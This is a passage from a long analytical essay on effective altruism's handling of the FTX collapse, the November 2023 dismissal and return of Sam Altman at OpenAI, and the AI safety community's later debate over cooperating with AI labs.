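The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a separate inquiry into EV's British charity in December 2022. The Commission examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money after the collapse, how they ran the charity, and how they handled conflicts of interest. Unlike Mintz's work, the inquiry led to a public report, the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

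The Charity Commission found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX failed. They set aside the money they had received from FTX and later returned about $4.2 million to the estate. They also excluded the two trustees with ties to FTX from decisions about the bankruptcy: Beckstead, who ran the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Both resigned from the board during the inquiry.

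The report is more critical of the years before the collapse. The two men had roles at both the charity and the FTX Foundation, and it was unclear at any given time which one they were acting for. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy. The charity had financial rules but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew. The Commission nevertheless found no evidence that conflicts over FTX money had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

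Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the Commission's report as a finding of "no wrongdoing", a phrase of EV's own. The Commission concluded that the inquiry had exposed weaknesses in the charity's governance and that the trustees had tried to correct them at the earliest opportunity. Its report does not cover the 2018 complaints or the Slack message, so it could not settle the argument about what leaders had known.

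### The case for a wider inquiry

In April 2024, days after Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked whether anyone was being paid to find out how EA had handled him. In *Why hasn’t EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024), he wrote that he wanted to know what had happened, and was wary of effective altruists making a show of accepting more blame than they deserved. He did not think better conduct by the movement would have prevented the fraud, but he thought people could, for example, have spread the word about the split at Alameda more widely.

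Within days, CEA staff, Habryka and a former EV board member confirmed that no such investigation had taken place. Bensinger also corrected two details. He had probably made the Mintz inquiry sound narrower than it was, since it might have touched on matters such as conflict-of-interest policies. He had also written that Julia Wise was calling for an investigation, but she told him she had only listed it as a possible project. A commenter pointed out that the list was headed "Projects and programs we'd like to see".

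The former board member was Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of EV's American charity in 2023. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), she said she had left because of significant disagreements with the board and with EA leaders over their actions before and after the collapse. She had kept this to herself because speaking out would be very hard on her and, she thought, change nothing. She wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and then been "uninterested in reforms or investigations". She asked for an external investigation with public results, and for clarity about who, if anyone, leads EA.

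Kagan had seen the board's decisions from the inside, and she supported several of them, including repaying the FTX estate and breaking up EV. Both facts make her criticism more credible. But she named no individuals and gave no examples, so others could not check it.

The anonymous writer who had compiled the October 2023 figures on the movement's decline tried to fill that gap with a post in July 2024. The writer thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader had known about the fraud or should have anticipated it, but criticized leaders for being slow to disclose basic facts about their ties to Bankman-Fried. Before he founded Alameda, he had given 80,000 Hours more than £100,000, at least a tenth of what it had raised in its first six years. He had also been one of CEA's largest donors and had worked there for about two months as director of development.

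These facts show that leaders had a reason to want the 2018 complaints to be wrong, since the complaints were about a colleague who had already helped to pay for their organisations and was likely to give more. MacAskill wrote that one of his main lessons from FTX was to consider people's incentives when predicting what they will do. He noted that he had not applied this lesson to his own willingness to trust a large donor.

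The post also argued that leaders' claims of reform could easily mislead. Robinson, who by then also headed CEA, had written in the Washington Post that the organization had reformed its governance by "replacing leadership on the board and the staff". Yet Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking, and Habryka, who had asked repeatedly, knew of nobody whom CEA had dismissed over FTX. MacAskill had noted that CEA, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy all had new chief executives, but he did not think FTX had directly caused the changes. He said that in some cases people had burned out from dealing with the aftermath. The charge is fair when applied to the Washington Post article. New leaders may well govern better, but most of the old ones appear to have left for reasons other than being held to account.

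Ozzie Gooen, who had worked on the 2023 reform project, replied that the movement's institutions were much weaker than critics imagined. He doubted that any EA group outside FTX would have seen it as its job to spend even $60,000 investigating FTX. Open Philanthropy thought the job belonged to somebody else, and CEA was taking FTX's money. The author agreed with this view of the problem, but thought the movement needed an inquiry precisely because nobody had properly diagnosed the weaknesses.

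### Reasons against it

Someone involved in the early response to the collapse gave Bensinger a mostly practical explanation. Lawyers were telling people not to talk about FTX, old confidentiality agreements covered some of the relevant meetings, and a court might force investigators to hand over whatever they learned. The people best placed to organise an inquiry were already overworked. Many of them also thought they knew what had happened and did not find it very interesting.

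The legal danger was real while the FTX estate was still deciding whom to sue. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive to fight, and a strong one could force an organisation to disclose embarrassing documents. But a commenter on MacAskill's post observed that a charity's lawyers focus on protecting their client and give little weight to whether a community understands a disaster. The commenter added that speaking can sometimes reduce the risk, because a specific denial may discourage a potential plaintiff. The legal argument also weakened for EV after it settled with the estate in December 2023, although MacAskill still worried in 2024 about provoking unfair lawsuits against himself or others.

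Lack of time explains the delay in early 2023 better than it explains the later inaction. EV's boards met twice a week for months, on top of their other work. One commenter estimated that a thorough inquiry would take perhaps 100 interviews and a year of one person's time. That is a lot to ask of people in a crisis, but it is modest for a movement that had already spent more than $750,000 on the Mintz investigation and related legal work.

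Others doubted that an inquiry would teach anybody much. A commenter on Kagan's post compared studying how warnings about Bankman-Fried had spread to studying gossip at a bank whose main defence against fraud was the hope that executives would hear rumours. The commenter thought rumours would be poor protection even if they spread better, and preferred to ask companies founded to earn money for charity to adopt some of the financial controls that American law requires of listed companies.

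One reply was that "rumour" is a misleading word for colleagues' reports of serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. Another was that the movement still relied on informal warnings, and that studying how they had failed might persuade it to find something better. The commenter was probably right that an inquiry into rumours would do little to detect the next fraud. But Kagan's complaint was that leaders had vouched for a man they had reason to distrust, and whether they had reason depends on what they had heard. MacAskill, for example, answered "Very much so!" when Elon Musk asked him in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

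It was also unclear who could order an inquiry. EV was responsible for its own projects and Open Philanthropy for its grants, but nobody was responsible for EA as a whole. Kagan suggested CEA as a logical organization to host the inquiry. By April 2024, MacAskill had come to think that somebody should take responsibility for managing the movement, and that it should be CEA. Robinson accepted that CEA had a role in stewarding the movement. By then, the lack of a responsible body was a weaker excuse for not holding an inquiry, since CEA could have commissioned one but chose not to.

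The most contested objection was that admitting fault would invite unfair blame. One commenter on Bensinger's post thought that outsiders would not believe an inquiry that cleared the movement, and that any fault it found would do disproportionate damage, hurting the causes the movement supports. Another commenter replied that this was the same kind of naive consequentialism that had helped produce FTX, and that the main purpose of an inquiry was to prevent further harm to the world, not to EA.

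Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's post, said that ordinary organisations in a scandal do often say little, but they also quickly remove the people closest to the trouble, whether or not those people are guilty. The reader argued that the movement had spared MacAskill and Beckstead this treatment because it would have been unfair, so it could not consistently refuse to find out what they had done. This is a persuasive answer. TIME had already published the accusations, so silence did not prevent blame and mainly left people who might have had a good defence without a credible way to make it.

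### Effective Ventures after FTX

Robinson published a long account of EV's reforms in October 2024. He wrote that EV had grown to about a dozen projects, with combined budgets of more than $100 million, while its management was still suited to a much smaller organisation. Its only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022. The boards had begun to discuss reform before the collapse but had mostly not acted.

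| | Before the collapse | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Management | The two boards took the main decisions themselves | Each charity hired a chief executive |
| Board members | Chosen largely for knowledge of EA and fields such as philosophy | All replaced, with more weight on integrity and operational experience |
| Checks on donors | A policy existed, but Robinson could not tell how much effort went into it | Background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 |
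| Spending | Some projects spent FTX money that had been promised but never arrived | Required reserves and clearer rules on when projects may spend |
| Conflicts of interest | Boards seldom discussed the policy | Written declarations, and a request to disclose conflicts at every vote |

EV also repaid the FTX estate $26,786,503 across its two charities. In late 2023 it began turning its projects into independent organisations, which Robinson expected to take up to two years, and it stopped taking on new ones. Because the projects were legally part of EV, one donor's scandal had affected all of them, including some that had nothing to gain from talking about FTX but would have shared the cost of any lawsuit.

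These reforms went well beyond a change of personnel, so the July post's criticism applies less to what EV later did than to how leaders first described it. Robinson also acknowledged that board members had left partly because of disagreement with the board and with EA leaders, though he did not say what the disagreement was about. He doubted that the new checks on donors, which rely mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, would have uncovered FTX's fraud. But EV now gives more weight to judgements about a donor's character, the kind of evidence that Mac Aulay and her colleagues had offered in 2018.

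Robinson still opposed a public investigation. He thought witnesses would talk only if the investigator promised to keep their accounts vague and anonymous, and that vague accounts would defeat the aim of rebuilding trust. In his view, an investigator from inside EA would not convince sceptics, and an outsider would struggle to understand the community. He also doubted that anyone would find much that the trial, journalists and authors had missed.

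The Charity Commission's report partly answers Robinson's concerns. It was written by outsiders and reached specific, useful conclusions while identifying the two trustees with conflicts of interest only by their roles. But the Commission had the legal power to compel people to provide information, and used it several times. A private investigator would have had to rely on volunteers, so Robinson's worry about reluctant witnesses is harder to dismiss than his worry about anonymity. Some of the open questions are too small to need a full inquiry. For example, members of the Slack channel could say who had read the July 2022 warning and whether anyone had acted on it.

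EV said it planned no further investigation, and no wider independent inquiry was publicly known by December 2026. The closest substitute is *To what extent & how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, which its anonymous author called a first attempt at such an inquiry. It goes through events in order and examines how EA might have contributed at each stage, how much that mattered and what should change. The author concluded that the lack of crypto exchange regulation had contributed more to the crime than EA had. A review like this can organise public information, but it cannot require anyone to explain what they knew.

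## The five days at OpenAI in November 2023 and the rival accounts of them

Effective altruists were still arguing about how to account for FTX when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, fifteen days after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. Two of the four directors behind the decision had ties to effective altruism, and within hours people were blaming the movement.

### The directors and their power

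The board's members were directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business, so they had a duty to put the non-profit's mission before the interests of investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified that a non-profit's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer was a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but the company's own review had already accepted that the board had this power.

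Three of the board's nine members had left, and the other six could not agree on replacements. The six were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. McCauley also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. D'Angelo was not known as an effective altruist, although he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana.

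Dismissing Altman took four votes, so Toner and McCauley could not have done it without D'Angelo and Sutskever. The directors had the legal authority to do this, but OpenAI could not run without Microsoft's computers or its own staff, and the board could not force Microsoft or the employees to stay.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement on OpenAI's website gives no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then resigned from the company.

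Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of Altman's firing, Courthouse News reported. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers to create a new company for Altman and anyone who followed him, according to California Insider. On Sunday night the board refused to take Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department.

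On Monday, about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and most of the rest soon joined them. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). The other three directors now faced opposition from almost the whole company. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

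The letter is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than it looks. According to a trial report on the site SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in Musk's case that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

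### Two explanations

In one account, effective altruists on the board tried to stop or slow AI progress and nearly destroyed a successful company. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) quotes Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blaming the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Some effective altruists believed a friendlier version of this account. They assumed the directors had acted because Altman was developing AI unsafely, and they were glad.

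The directors said they had dismissed Altman as chief executive because they could not believe him. Shear said he had checked their reasoning before replacing Altman, and that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Brad Lightcap, an executive who stayed with the company under Altman, told staff on the Saturday that the cause was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety or finances. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, also concluded early that Altman's conduct explained the dismissal.

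In the first few days, people on both sides of the fight denied that it was about safety. But none of them publicly gave an example of anything untrue that Altman had told the board.

### What came out by May 2024

In December 2023, the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board that autumn about Altman, whom they described as psychologically abusive. According to TIME, these complaints had led the directors to expect more support from the executive team than they got.

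Other reports described a fight over Toner's seat. In October 2023, she had co-written an academic paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. Altman then approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. The New Yorker reported that when the directors discussed these conversations with each other, some felt he had misrepresented them as wanting her removed. The New York Times identified McCauley as the director whose views he had allegedly misstated. Someone familiar with Altman's side told the New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

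Removing Toner would have made it easier for Altman to fill the empty seats with allies, so each side had reason to think the other was trying to take control. These reports relied heavily on anonymous sources, who were close to the events but also had a side to defend.

In her first interview, on 7 December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the problem was trust, not AI safety. She also wrote online that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She was more specific on a podcast in May 2024, described in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright, and that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing him when he began trying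 to push her out.

Toner knew firsthand what the directors had discussed, but she also had a reputation to repair. Admitting a safety motive would have pleased some people in her field but confirmed what everyone else suspected, so her denial proves little by itself. Her account of ChatGPT's release has some support from Shivon Zilis, another former director. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Zilis's testimony that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release happening without any communication with the board. Zilis is hardly neutral either, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

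Between Toner's two interviews, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. It read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that their 17 November statement gave their reasons accurately. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America overstated this as a finding that his removal "wasn't warranted".

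The new board had a stake in the result because it was responsible for a company that had already taken Altman back. The summary is therefore a poor guide to whether he lied, which it does not address. It is better evidence of what the directors who dismissed him were thinking, since OpenAI's new leaders had little reason to flatter them. However, OpenAI was selling its products, so it also had an interest in a finding that nobody had acted out of concern for their safety.

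Doubts about the review have since grown. In April 2026, the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Zvi's summary in *OpenAI #16*, the review had focused on possible crimes, and some board members told the reporters that another review might be needed because of doubts about the first one's integrity.

### Sutskever's memos and the trial

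The most detailed evidence came from Sutskever's sworn deposition in Musk's case in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo he had written at their request. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss him.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had checked very little of the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to several people whose experiences the memo described, and said that doing so "didn't occur to me". One section alleged that Altman had misreported a company lawyer's opinion to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from OpenAI's safety board. Sutskever had never asked the lawyer about this, and he did not know whether the model had gone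 through the review. He said he had not learned anything that changed his mind about the episode, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Keach Hagey's reporting for the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 partly filled this gap. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #12* that the lawyer denied giving the opinion Altman attributed to him. Hagey also reported that Altman claimed three improvements to GPT-4 had received safety approval, and that Toner found only one had. The GPT-4 allegation is more serious for the board because a director checked it herself.

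Farrow and Marantz described about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled. That count may include a separate memo he wrote about Brockman. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that the two journalists also interviewed more than 100 people. They found many alleged deceptions by Altman, such as offering two people the same job and misleading colleagues about safety requirements, but no single decisive piece of evidence. They also drew on notes by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI after clashing with Altman and now ran its main competitor.

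Most of the main figures testified under oath when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and has a competing AI company, argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that his lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) covers several of these witnesses.

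| Witness | Interests | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Lost her seat and had a decision to defend | No single cause, but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight |
| McCauley | The same | The directors had "real doubts" about trusting what Altman told them |
| Sutskever | Founded another AI company, but still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which was probably paying his legal fees | He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, then backed his return to save the company |
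| Murati | Supplied much of the evidence against Altman and now had her own AI company | Altman was sometimes deceptive and set executives against each other, but she wanted him to stay |
| Nadella | Ran OpenAI's largest investor | The directors gave him no clear reasons, and the dismissal was "amateur city" |

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

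### Trust, safety and the attempt to stop AI

The evidence strongly favours the directors' account of their own motives. Toner testified that one starting point was Sutskever bringing her his concerns. He was unlikely to be acting for effective altruism, since he thought her paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her. He had been waiting for a time when most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The directors' choice of successors is also hard to reconcile with a plan to stop AI. Murati ran OpenAI's research and products, and Shear took the job on the understanding that the company would keep selling its models.

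It is less certain whether the directors were right about Altman. People who worked closely with him describe the same habits, and Sutskever did so even though he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success. But his memo relied so heavily on Murati that the two should not count as independent witnesses. Zvi thinks the alleged lie about McCauley was enough by itself to justify firing Altman. That is reasonable if the lie happened as reported, because a board cannot supervise a chief executive who misreports its members' opinions to one another.

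Safety did play some part. Some of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews. In another case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the required approval, and McCauley learned of it from an employee after Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. She testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever had reportedly said that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI" (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). The directors seem to have cared about Altman's honesty partly because they expected the technology to become dangerous, which is different from wanting to halt it.

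Two episodes after the dismissal best support the hostile account. In one, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply is defensible as a statement about a charity whose duty is to humanity, since a company could become so dangerous that its failure would serve the mission. Sutskever agreed that such extreme cases were imaginable, but thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. Employees worried about their jobs could easily hear Toner's remark as a wish to see the company fail.

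That same weekend, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed it, recalled that Toner was the most supportive. He did not know which company had approached the other. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and that its former head, Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Some directors were apparently willing to hand OpenAI to a company with closer ties to the movement. But Sutskever said the talks began after the dismissal, and a merger would have created a larger AI developer.

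### How the directors lost

Even sympathetic observers think the directors carried out the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found they had rushed it, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. The directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the haste on the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

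The board's handling of Murati did the most damage. It was counting on her support, but by Hagey's account it did not tell her why it had dismissed Altman when it asked her to replace him. The board kept quiet largely to protect her as a source, but as Zvi observes, that cannot explain why it kept the reasons from Murati herself. She pressed the board for a fuller justification, did not get one that satisfied her, and came to fear that the company would fall apart.

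Secrecy before the vote made some sense. Sutskever thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear", and the majority was fragile enough that Sutskever himself changed his mind within three days. The board's silence afterwards is harder to defend. If the directors' version is right, they knew firsthand that they had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Toner had found only one of the three safety approvals, and that Altman had given a false account of McCauley's views. They could have told employees all of this on the first weekend without exposing Murati.

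Evidence might not have been enough to win over the staff, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and their shares gave them a strong reason to want the crisis over. But the directors asked people to accept a serious accusation against a popular chief executive without any evidence, which made it easy for others to attribute a motive to the board.

### Why the first account lasted

In November 2023, it was easy to believe that effective altruism explained Altman's firing. The Wall Street Journal reported that fears about the movement's influence had been growing inside OpenAI, particularly after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and that some of them centred on Toner. She did not give detailed examples of Altman's conduct until six months later.

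News coverage also kept linking the dismissal to AI safety and effective altruism. In December 2023, Robison reported Toner's denial that the dismissal was about safety, but then described effective altruism's caution about AGI as apparently "at the core of the clash". In June 2025, Nolan wrote that the dismissal had initially been attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety", although the board's statement did not mention safety. Zvi complained that even Hagey's article, which he considered the best account of the crisis, opened with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman over dinner that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI.

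Zvi mainly blames Altman's allies for spreading this story. He is not neutral, since he shares the community's fears about AI, and he relied partly on anonymous sources, but later testimony has mostly supported his account of the directors' motives. He also thinks dwelling on the directors' blunders distracts from Altman's conduct, because those directors have left and Altman still runs the company.

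Some effective altruists thought the movement had brought the blame on itself. Within hours of the announcement, members publicly pointed out that two of the four remaining directors had ties to EA, and their comments spread on Twitter. Others praised the directors for putting safety first, though nobody yet knew whether they had. One member asked friends of Toner and McCauley to urge them to explain themselves or step down. Another replied that the two owed an explanation to OpenAI's staff and to whoever had appointed them, not to effective altruists. The two may have had no duty to explain themselves to the movement, but Open Philanthropy had openly described its 2017 grant as a way to influence OpenAI, so even outsiders who weren't hostile to EA could see the dismissal as an attempt to use that influence.

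## Cooperation with the labs reconsidered, from December 2023

When Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats, the AI safety community lost a position at OpenAI that it had spent years building. In December 2023, a member of the community concluded on the EA Forum that the whole approach had failed. The author wrote that safety advocates had been almost exclusively friendly to AI companies, especially OpenAI. They had bet tens of millions of dollars and nearly a decade on the belief that board seats would bring influence, and had avoided useful work that the companies might see as hostile. "We were wrong", the author wrote, after admitting to being as guilty as anyone.

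### Pushback or principle

The author wanted advocates to stay generally friendly but to push back "in a measured way" against OpenAI, or preferably against Altman himself. Prominent people could start an open letter about his conduct for thousands of others to sign. Somebody could investigate the allegations against him in depth, or a donor could pay a professional firm to do it. Advocates could also encourage governments to scrutinize OpenAI and Microsoft more closely. The author planned to talk to friends at OpenAI who had demanded the board's resignation before learning why it had acted, and compared them to ExxonMobil employees who threaten to quit unless the company gets rid of its environmental overseers.

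One reader replied that Altman was a very experienced political operator who had just beaten two senior effective altruists, and advised advocates to pick easier fights. The reader also thought that several of the proposals were aggressive, and that anyone who favoured aggression should say so openly. Another reader answered that the directors had lost inside a company where Microsoft and the staff had strong reasons to push ahead, whereas ambitious politicians had different incentives because the public increasingly seemed to want regulation.

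That answer supports the appeal to governments but barely supports the open letter. The author wanted the letter to accuse Altman of scheming to remove safety advocates from the board, before anyone had published much evidence of what he had done. Advocates would have repeated the directors' mistake of making a serious accusation they could not back up. Journalists and Musk's lawyers later did much of the investigating the author had in mind.

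In a forum thread about Altman, another member asked what lesson the community should draw. This member thought effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with him. They had lent him money and credibility without good reason to trust him, and had mostly kept quiet about OpenAI's faults. Toner had even apologised to the company for mild criticism in an academic paper. Then the directors had fired him without warning. The member was unsure whether effective altruists should get better at politics, do less of it and act on principle, or combine the two. The member also allowed that they might have had little leverage and used it about as well as anyone could expect.

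The longest reply argued that the directors had been in a weak position because their only power was what Altman had given them. He had co-founded OpenAI, interviewed everyone it hired, and designed a board that could dismiss him. Open Philanthropy had its seat because he had invited it, and he could have covered the $30 million himself. The reply also argued that the directors took so long to distrust him because someone determined to keep control does not usually give others the power to remove him.

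The member who had asked the question still saw things the community could have done. It could have asked early on whether Altman was giving power away to restrain his future self or to gain status by looking careful about safety. If he wanted restraint, the community could have asked for stronger safeguards while he was willing to grant them. It could also have publicly made its support conditional on remaining free to criticise OpenAI, and pressed the company to let former employees do the same. Most of these steps would have been easy, but only while Altman still wanted the community's approval.

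### What the 2017 grant bought

The argument over strategy led people back to the grant that had first put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) had wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations outside universities and government that explicitly aimed to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment work, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who did it. It expected OpenAI to matter far more than groups that worked only on the risks if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

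OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed the larger partnership in response. Critics soon asked what OpenAI was getting. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman reasoned in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be gaining something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

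Hoffman wrote this six years before the board crisis, without the benefit of hindsight. A LessWrong commenter later argued that the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit and softened what could have been loud criticism from an influential group. The December 2023 post partly supports this argument, since its author admitted that advocates had held back for fear of seeming hostile.

Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the seat was meant to last a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time". The seat gave him a real vote. After Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed only four directors: Brockman, Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman. According to one forum participant's reconstruction, people worried about AI risk may have held at least half the votes by the end of 2020, although that involves guessing what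 some directors believed.

The arrangement lapsed after three years, apparently with little public notice. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Toner in practice replaced him, but as forum members understood it, Open Philanthropy no longer had a formal claim to a seat. One LessWrong commenter thought losing the seat had destroyed the value of the deal, and was surprised that nobody seemed to have fought harder to keep it.

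Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. Both men were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Once the Amodeis had founded Anthropic, a competitor, Karnofsky could not easily stay on OpenAI's board. The community was trying to influence OpenAI through its board and Anthropic through its founders, and it lost an experienced director at OpenAI because of its success with Anthropic.

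Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant by asking whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and how closely the two organizations agreed on the main risks. OpenAI was clearly still a leading lab. The two may also have remained fairly close on the risks, since Shear, after briefly running OpenAI, saw no significant difference between Altman and the directors in their views on the dangers of AI. But the directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust him, and the review questions did not cover whether OpenAI's leaders were honest or would accept being overruled. Like the movement with Bankman-Fried, Open Philanthropy had judged its partner partly by shared beliefs, describing OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

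It is much harder to say whether the partnership changed anything at OpenAI. A forum member recalled that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had once said it led to positive changes and had not been a bad decision. She could not describe the changes because of a confidentiality agreement. Another commenter, who referred to Open Philanthropy as "we" and had discussed the matter with Karnofsky, said Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people connected with the grant, and outsiders cannot check them.

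The grant may have done harm by speeding up AI. The commenter who had spoken to Karnofsky thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it, and that the company would most likely have raised its next round a little earlier. A sceptic replied that frontier research depends on luck as well as money, and compared it to OpenAI paying $1 million for each draw from an urn, with a 1 per cent chance each time of finding an impressive model.

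The answer then depends on how much other money OpenAI had. With $100 million, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and another $30 million would raise that to 73 per cent. With $1 billion, success would be almost certain even without the grant. The founders' early pledges favour the grant's defenders, but a company can't spend a pledge until it is paid. The grant probably had a small effect on the pace of AI, and the endorsement may have helped OpenAI more than the money. Nobody can measure the endorsement's effect, because that would require knowing who would have refused to join OpenAI, or criticised it sooner, if Open Philanthropy had stayed away.

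### Ngo on seeking power

In 2024, Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that the AI safety community as a whole is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He was describing the effect of its actions, not accusing anyone of selfishness. His examples included raising large sums of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, preferring to hire and fund people who worry about AI, keeping research secret, and recruiting students.

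Every group that wants results seeks some power, but Ngo thought this community did so more than most advocacy groups because it was unusually focused on consequences, felt that time was short, and concentrated on a like-minded elite. He argued that society resists people who seem to be gathering power, whatever their stated motives. This resistance is sensible, since people often invent good reasons for wanting control. The backlash had already included attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, and a movement for faster, open AI development.

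Finally, Ngo claimed that bids for power would become riskier. As more people realised the value of controlling AI, the fights over it would get bigger and attract opponents who were extremely good at winning them. He recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and preventing anyone from gaining too much control. He also wanted advocates to care less about whether decision-makers already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, since competent people would recognise the danger as it became more obvious. In a later addition, he warned against thinking it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. He argued that people who think this way try to control others, provoke resistance, become more worried, and then seek even more control.

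The November 2023 crisis fits this description fairly well. Four directors, two of whom had ties to effective altruism, removed Sam Altman, a popular chief executive. Outsiders quickly saw this as a bid for control by the movement, although the evidence points to distrust of Altman. But OpenAI had given the directors the authority to remove him, and having that legitimate power did not protect them from suspicion.

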